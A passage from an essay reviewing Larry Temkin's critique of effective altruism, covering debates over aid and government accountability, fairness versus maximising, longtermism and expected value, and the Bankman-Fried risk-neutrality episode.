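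MacAskill allows that the dilemma could arise in other ways, for instance if harms multiplied while benefits added up, but he knows of no evidence for this. Harm that comes early is a better explanation of how it could arise. Suppose a hundred people donate, and each gift does one unit of good. The first ten gifts wreck the government's accountability, which does 200 units of harm, and the other ninety do no further damage. Any one donor, taking the other 99 gifts as given, does one unit of good and no harm, yet together they do 100 units of good and 200 of harm. If each gift instead did more harm than the last, then by the time the total was negative, each further gift would be harmful too, and a careful donor could in principle notice.

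So Temkin's dilemma can survive without his anti-additive principle. Accountability could work this way, since a government that already depends on foreign money has little accountability left to lose, but someone would have to show that it does.

### MacAskill on the evidence

Most of MacAskill's reply is about evidence. Temkin admits near the end of his article that he has offered none for his worries, and leaves the task of finding it to social scientists. MacAskill counts over 150 uses of words like "may", "might" and "possible" in the article. He complains that Temkin relies almost wholly on one chapter of one popular book, though thousands of other economists have studied the subject. He also argues that a mere possibility of harm would be a reason to avoid too many other things. Buying goods made in poor countries might also draw skilled workers away from other jobs or help to pay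 bribes, but few people would stop buying them for that reason.

This criticism of the article is fair if Temkin meant to advise people against giving, but it is weaker against his more modest claim that donors had been overconfident. Donors have reason for doubt if nobody has looked for harms, but they can't decide what to do on that basis.

MacAskill then distinguished aid in general from the best health programmes. He thought a reasonable person could believe either that aid modestly increases economic growth or that nobody knows its effect. There are only about 80 countries to compare, and donors may send more money to places that are already poorer, so aid could be correlated with poverty even if it helped. The same problem weakens Deaton's comparison.

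But a private donor needn't care much about that debate, which is mostly about money that governments give one another to promote growth. A donor can choose a charity that prevents disease instead. Foreign aid paid for about a third of the campaign that eradicated smallpox, which MacAskill credits with saving more than 60 million lives since 1980. Deaton himself wrote that health campaigns had saved millions of lives. The average record of aid is also weak evidence of how well its best projects work, just as the average effect of herbal remedies is weak evidence of whether turmeric relieves depression.

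MacAskill's main example was the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out insecticide-treated bednets and was recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Many trials show that such nets reduce illness and death from malaria. In 2019 MacAskill estimated that saving a life this way might cost as little as a few thousand dollars. The foundation has its partners survey households every six months for two and a half years, and more than 80% of nets were still hanging after the first six months. GiveWell had also looked into whether people fish with the nets and whether other funders would have paid for them anyway. Some questions remained open, such as how much the nets add to insecticide resistance in mosquitoes and how much the programme draws skilled workers from other jobs.

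The evidence from trials of bed nets is much better than what Temkin had on the other side, but it is mainly about malaria. A trial compares places that get nets with places that don't, and both have the same national government. If aid makes that government less accountable, it does so for both groups, so the comparison can't detect the effect.

### A broader idea of effectiveness

*Being Good in a World of Uncertainty*, Theodore Lechterman's reply in the same journal, accepted Temkin's critique and asked what to do about it. Lechterman blamed the way effective altruists define effectiveness. Trials can track only certain interventions and miss long-term effects on institutions. If we tested foods only for their immediate effects, he wrote, sugar would look like the best nutrition. He wanted evaluators to weigh effects on institutions alongside gains in health. Since nobody yet knows how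 to measure these institutional effects well, he thought the best use of a donation might be to fund research on how to measure them.

A broader measure would help, but it wouldn't remove the each-we dilemma. An evaluator may be unable to detect one charity's effect on a national government even when looking for it, whereas someone who eats too much sugar can see the harm in their own body.

Lechterman also suggested forms of aid that leave more power with the recipients, who could have a say in how projects are run or take them over after a fixed period. He doubted that cash transfers would solve the accountability problem, because people who can rely on foreign money have less reason to make demands on the state. He thought the largest gains would probably come from changing international rules, such as rules that let dictators sell a country's resources, rules that keep medicines expensive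 and rules that stop workers from migrating. He found it odd that effective altruists worked on reducing risks from asteroids and artificial intelligence but were so cautious about global poverty.

### Does private aid damage governments?

MacAskill's distinction between official aid and private charity matters only if private charity is less harmful to accountability. Temkin's book deals with this in a footnote, according to Marcos Picchio's review. The footnote says that most development economists would regard the difference as one of degree, but cites no study. Deaton had similarly suggested in passing that schools and clinics run by charities may free up government money for other things.

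The aid researcher Terence Wood tests the argument in Devpolicy's *Is it morally wrong to donate to NGOs?* (2023). Between 2015 and 2019, official aid came to less than a tenth of government revenue in more than half of the countries that received it. Private aid is smaller still. In Australia, where the data are good, donations to aid charities are about a quarter of the government's aid. Private aid also goes to communities and families, so it doesn't free governments from having to collect taxes. People who are less poor may even be better able to hold their rulers to account.

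Wood adds that Temkin hardly mentions the research on aid and governance, which includes statistical comparisons, experiments and fieldwork. The results differ by type of aid, but Wood judges that they don't support the view that aid, and charities' aid in particular, tends to make governments worse. This is a serious problem for Temkin, because his case against giving in the most aid-dependent countries rests largely on Deaton's mechanism. However, much of this research concerns official aid, and Wood's averages are least informative about the small group of very dependent countries that worry Temkin most.

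The closure of USAID, the main US aid agency, in 2025 and the end of many programmes it had funded may eventually provide a better test of Deaton's argument. If he is right, some of the affected governments should slowly become more answerable to their citizens. But people can die within months of losing treatment, while a tax system and its politics may take a decade or more to change. Early death counts would therefore seem to count against him even if he were right about the long run. The cuts also fell on official aid, so they are only indirect evidence about private donations.

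Temkin said on the John Templeton Foundation's podcast that, despite his worries, he still supports Oxfam and three of GiveWell's four top-rated charities. He now also gives more to work on human trafficking, human rights and refugees, and pays more attention to poor people in richer countries, where he thinks aid is less likely to prop up a bad government.

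## 2022 onwards: the objection to doing the most good

An effective altruist could accept most of what Temkin says about the harms of aid and keep the goal of doing the most good, by giving the money elsewhere when a donation does more harm than good. Temkin grants this on Then Do Better. *Being Good in a World of Need* also objects to the goal itself, on the grounds that doing the most good is only one part of being good.

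Picchio, who thinks this is the book's most important contribution, explains that Temkin takes one kind of reason from each of the main traditions in ethics. These reasons concern outcomes, virtues such as compassion, and duties and rights. All three kinds favour saving the child in Singer's pond, so nobody has to ask which matters most. Temkin is interested in cases where they conflict.

### A doctor in the slum or in the village

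VillageReach, a charity that works mostly in Africa, tries to get health care to remote places with poor roads and few medical staff. Temkin told Yeoh that this is an inefficient way to save lives. A doctor in Kibera, a huge slum in Nairobi, can reach hundreds of thousands of people, whereas a remote village may have a hundred inhabitants or fewer.

He defends the charity on the grounds that a village child's life is worth as much as a city child's, so both should have an equal chance of living to a normal age. Effective altruists also believe that all lives have equal worth, but they take this as a reason to save as many as possible. Suppose a budget can save either ten children in the city or one in the village. Funding the city saves nine more lives. But if every budget offers a similar choice, always saving the most lives gives village children no chance at all.

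That does seem unfair, but avoiding the unfairness means nine more deaths each time, and Temkin doesn't say how many lives fairness is worth. If $30,000 could either treat one person with AIDS or save twenty people with rehydration tablets, he does feel drawn to saving the twenty. He wants VillageReach to be among the charities people support, which is easy to accept when there is plenty of money but much harder when there isn't.

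Yeoh pointed out that Britain's National Health Service already makes compromises of this kind. It usually pays up to about £30,000 for an extra year of life in good health, but it pays far more to treat premature babies and people with rare genetic diseases, partly because they have no other treatment.

But VillageReach may not be the best example. Temkin finds it odd that GiveWell gave it a top rating for years. GiveWell looks for charities that do a lot of good per dollar, so the rating is some evidence that VillageReach was efficient. Sending a doctor to a tiny village is expensive, but other ways of helping remote places, such as improving the supply of vaccines, might not be.

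### The $5,000 watch

Temkin's best case against always doing the most good is a version of the pond example in which the passer-by is wearing a $5,000 watch. The watch isn't waterproof, and he can't take it off in time. He is about to jump in when he realises that he could sell the watch and give the money to a charity that would save two children. So he phones the emergency services, leaves the child to drown, goes to work, and later sells the watch and donates the $5,000.

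Two children live instead of one, but Temkin thinks there is something deeply wrong with what the man did and with anyone who could do it. Most people would surely agree. His first explanation is that a person with the right virtues would feel compelled to jump in. His second is that coming face to face with someone in need creates a special duty to that person. He mentions Martin Buber and Emmanuel Levinas, philosophers who made such encounters central to morality. Temkin doesn't go that far, but he thinks they matter even in small things. He thinks letting a shop door slam in the face of someone you have just looked in the eye shows a lack of respect that not sending a cheque abroad doesn't.

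Picchio notes that Temkin agrees with Singer that the general duty to help others is as strong for people far away as for people nearby. The duty to rescue is separate, and both duties apply in the pond example. So people's certainty about the pond example is a poor guide to how strong the general duty is on its own.

That is a problem for Singer's use of the example, but it leaves much of his conclusion unrefuted. The watch case is about which children to save when the man can't save them all. It gives no reason to keep $5,000 that could save two children when nobody is drowning nearby.

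Temkin also makes a weaker argument, that a cheque to a charity pays for salaries, petrol and the rent on an office in Boston, and that nobody feels the same moral pressure to pay for those as to save a life. But if the only way to reach the drowning child were to hire a boat, the passer-by would have to pay for it.

### Temkin on longtermism

By 2022 many leading effective altruists had turned from poverty to existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. Temkin names Ord, MacAskill and Beckstead among them, and says many in the movement saw the problems with aid before he did. He agrees that people should work on pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, but objects to doing so at the expense of the world's poorest people. He thinks the urgency of their need can sometimes outweigh what would be best in the long run.

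He also thinks longtermists are right that moral philosophy used to neglect the future, and he credits Parfit with exposing this. People had assumed that an act is wrong only if it leaves somebody worse off. But large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so they change which people will exist. Suppose one policy leads to future people with a welfare of 200, a decent life, and another leads to different people with a welfare of 500. Choosing the first harms nobody, because the people at 200 would otherwise never have been born, but it still seems the worse choice. This is Parfit's non-identity problem, and it suggests that we can act wrongly towards the future without making any particular person worse off.

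Temkin objects that longtermists filled this gap with expected value. He calls Beckstead's thesis brilliant but says it treats expected utility theory as the fundamental principle of rational choice. In his own book, Temkin illustrates where he thinks this leads, using numbers he admits are artificial.

A fund can pay for either Poverty Elimination, which is certain to give a hundred million people long, good lives in place of short, miserable ones, or Asteroid Deflector, which has a one in a thousand chance of working. The chance that an asteroid will wipe out life in the next 200 years is 1 in 250,000, so the deflector raises humanity's chance of survival by four in a billion. If humanity survives, there is a 90% chance of a future in which 100 billion people at a time live extremely well for 500 million years. On Temkin's scale, that future has an expected value of 9 × 10²¹, measured in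 units of welfare multiplied by years.

| Project | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty Elimination | 100 million people × (75 good years × 100 + 15 miserable years avoided × 50) | 825 billion |
| Asteroid Deflector | 4 in a billion × 9 × 10²¹ | 36,000 billion |
| Backup for a part with a 5% chance of failing | 5% × 36,000 billion | 1,800 billion |
| Second backup, if the first has a 50% chance of failing | 50% × 1,800 billion | 900 billion |

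Anyone who always follows expected value will choose the deflector, and then each of the backups, over helping the poor. Temkin would choose Poverty Elimination every time. He says he understands the arithmetic but doesn't accept that it settles what we ought to do.

Beckstead told Temkin that a deflector like this would be among the least effective ways to reduce existential risk, and that effective altruists expect returns thousands or millions of times better from work on nuclear weapons policy, artificial intelligence and threats to liberal democracy. MacAskill thinks careful work on global catastrophes is more cost-effective than distributing bed nets, even counting only deaths in the next hundred years. If he is right, longtermists don't need tiny probabilities or a vast future to justify what they fund now. Temkin replies that once longtermists had paid for all the better projects,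 expected value theory would still require them to fund the deflector before helping the poor. That is correct, but it means the example tests the theory rather than criticizing how longtermists currently spend their money.

He raised two more objections in the interview. One is that longtermists care too much about humans. If total happiness is what counts, it might be cheaper to breed cockroaches that feel a little pleasure and send billions of them into space. Anyone who finds this absurd presumably thinks that art, knowledge or achievement has a value that no number of small pleasures can match. This is a good argument against simply adding up happiness, but a weaker one against trying to prevent human extinction, because if art and knowledge matter that much, losing the only species known to produce them would be a disaster.

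Temkin's other objection is that the universe is so large that it probably contains many other beings with good lives, and humanity's survival may therefore add very little to the total good. This is his least convincing argument on the subject. Nobody knows whether such beings exist. If they do, losing humanity's future would still be just as large a loss. And if being a tiny part of the total made something unimportant, the people in poverty whom he wants to help first would be unimportant too.

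### What reviewers made of the book

Reviewers praised the moral argument more than the evidence about aid. In a February 2025 review for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, David O'Brien called Temkin's case "patient, careful, and rigorous". He contrasted Temkin, who thinks the obligations of the affluent are far from clear, with the many effective altruists who think those obligations are relatively clear.

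Picchio also admired the pluralism but concluded that the book isn't the devastating critique of effective altruism that some readers might want. His reason is close to MacAskill's, that Deaton's argument may not apply to the private health programmes that effective altruists mostly fund. He thinks Temkin should have asked when Deaton is right rather than what follows if Deaton is right. That seems a better question, because a donor could act on the answer.

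Cowen was glad that somebody had taken effective altruism seriously enough to evaluate it at such a high level. On Marginal Revolution he told everyone in the movement to think about Temkin's work, though he wanted much more on innovation and economic growth. He also thought that rejecting expected utility theory could make a big difference in practice. He guessed that Temkin would not play "double or nothing" with the world's population at odds of 51 to 49, whereas Sam Bankman-Fried seemed to want to.

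### Double or nothing with the Earth

Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was at the time the largest single source of money for effective altruist and longtermist projects. Cowen had asked him about the bet in January 2022, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*. The bet has a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance of making everything disappear, and Cowen asked whether he would take it and keep taking it.

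Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so someone who cares only about expected value should accept. After ten rounds, the expected value has risen by about 22% (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22). But the chance that anyone is left is only 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12%, and the average is above 1 only because the rare winner has 1,024 Earths. Expected value also rises with every further round, so the same person should keep accepting, but a player who never stops is certain to lose everything eventually.

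Bankman-Fried accepted the bet as a pure hypothetical, with some reservations. For example, he wanted to assume that the two Earths couldn't interact, since otherwise people might have settled the second one anyway. Cowen suggested that repeated play would end in nonexistence, as in the St Petersburg paradox, a puzzle about a game whose prize keeps doubling. Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence". He felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare.

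People can refuse this bet without giving up any of the axioms that Temkin questions. Expected utility theory allows someone to value a second Earth less than the first, which makes refusing rational. The bet is a problem only for people who also believe that twice as many equally happy people are exactly twice as good. Bankman-Fried believed something like this, but many effective altruists don't.

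### Wiblin and Bankman-Fried on risk

Similar questions came up in two interviews on the 80,000 Hours podcast, though neither was about Temkin or a response to him. Wiblin interviewed Bankman-Fried in February 2022, and the episode came out that April (80,000 Hours, 2022). Bankman-Fried argued that good has no diminishing returns. He also thought a donor could usefully spend at least $100 billion, so it made sense to take large risks. He had started FTX believing it had a 20% chance of success, and said nobody else at the company was as optimistic.

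Wiblin said that gambling $10 billion for an equal chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for someone who wanted the money for themselves, but "not so crazy" for an altruist, who should "kind of want to just be risk neutral". Bankman-Fried completely agreed. He thought there was a less than 10% chance that he would end up with under $1 billion to give away.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 (80,000 Hours, 2022), and 80,000 Hours withdrew its praise of Bankman-Fried. Wiblin's original description of the episode had said that a donor should prefer a 10% chance of $15 billion to a certain $1 billion, because the gamble's expected value is $1.5 billion. In *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, Wiblin (2022) explained that this was wrong or at least oversimplified. A foundation funds its best projects first, so its last billion does less good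 than its first. He would lean towards the certain billion, and he called risk neutrality about dollars at that scale "severely misguided". He also regretted not asking Bankman-Fried about risks that could leave the world worse off than if he had done nothing.

Whether the gamble is better depends on how quickly returns diminish. It is better only if $15 billion does more than ten times as much good as $1 billion. Suppose that each doubling of the money in a field does the same amount of good. If $15 billion would double the field's funding, the gamble is very slightly better. If it would multiply the funding by five, the certain billion is clearly better. Wiblin thought the figure for the causes Bankman-Fried cared about was in that range, so his cautious answer is reasonable but not obvious.

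His correction doesn't answer Temkin, because it is about money. A donor can be cautious with dollars and still try to maximise expected good. In the bet on the Earth and the asteroid example, the numbers already stand for lives or welfare, so the diminishing value of extra money is no reason for caution.

### Ord on the perils of maximising

Wiblin's September 2023 interview with Ord for 80,000 Hours is the one closest to Temkin's concerns. It came two months before a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Ord said he isn't a utilitarian and explained why trying to achieve every last bit of good can be dangerous, even for people who care a great deal about outcomes.

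Suppose you can save one life, 99 lives or 100 lives. A strict maximiser says that saving 100 is the only right choice. Ord thinks it matters most to avoid the option that saves one, since 99 is nearly as good as 100. In real life, getting from 99 to 100 may also damage other things that matter. A new runner gets fitter and happier at first, but one who will give up anything for a faster time may lose friends and a career over the last few seconds. People first make the improvements that require the least sacrifice, so the last ones tend to do the most harm to the things they aren't measuring.

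Wiblin suggested changing the movement's phrase from "doing the most good" to "do most of the good that you can". Ord liked the idea, though he thought the marketing needed work. He prefers to strive for excellence rather than perfection. Wiblin added that the last few steps of maximising may also be the most reckless. Ord replied that expected value is probably the dominant theory of how to deal with risk, but that more cautious theories have some credibility.

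Ord was reluctant to blame the collapse of FTX on this kind of reasoning. He thought Bankman-Fried had made bets that were bad even in expectation, because effective altruism already had plenty of money and additional money would have done less good. Wiblin leaned towards explaining the collapse by personality or error. If they are right, FTX is a poor test of whether it is wrong to maximise expected value, because maximising it would have meant taking fewer risks.

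Ord's position leads to much of the same advice as Temkin's, but for different reasons. Temkin is confident that fairness, duty and virtue matter in their own right. Ord is unsure which moral theory is correct, so he gives weight to several. Killing a million people to save a million and one might be right under utilitarianism, but it is terrible under every other theory, and Ord would never be tempted to do it. He adds that even someone certain that only happiness matters has reason to hold back, because other people have different values and it is useful to cooperate with them.

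He also distinguishes between what makes an act right and how people should make decisions. A person who constantly calculates what will produce the most happiness may produce less of it, through bias and self-deception. A consequentialist could use this to explain the watch case. The world may go better if people rescue drowning children without calculating, even if calculation would occasionally have favoured walking away. Temkin himself partly defends such rescues in this way. Picchio quotes him as saying that human life would be "sadder, bleaker, colder" without the impulse to make them. But this explanation makes the duty to the drowning child depend on the good that the impulse does in general. Temkin thinks the man owes something to that particular child, and would still owe it even if leaving her to drown did more good.
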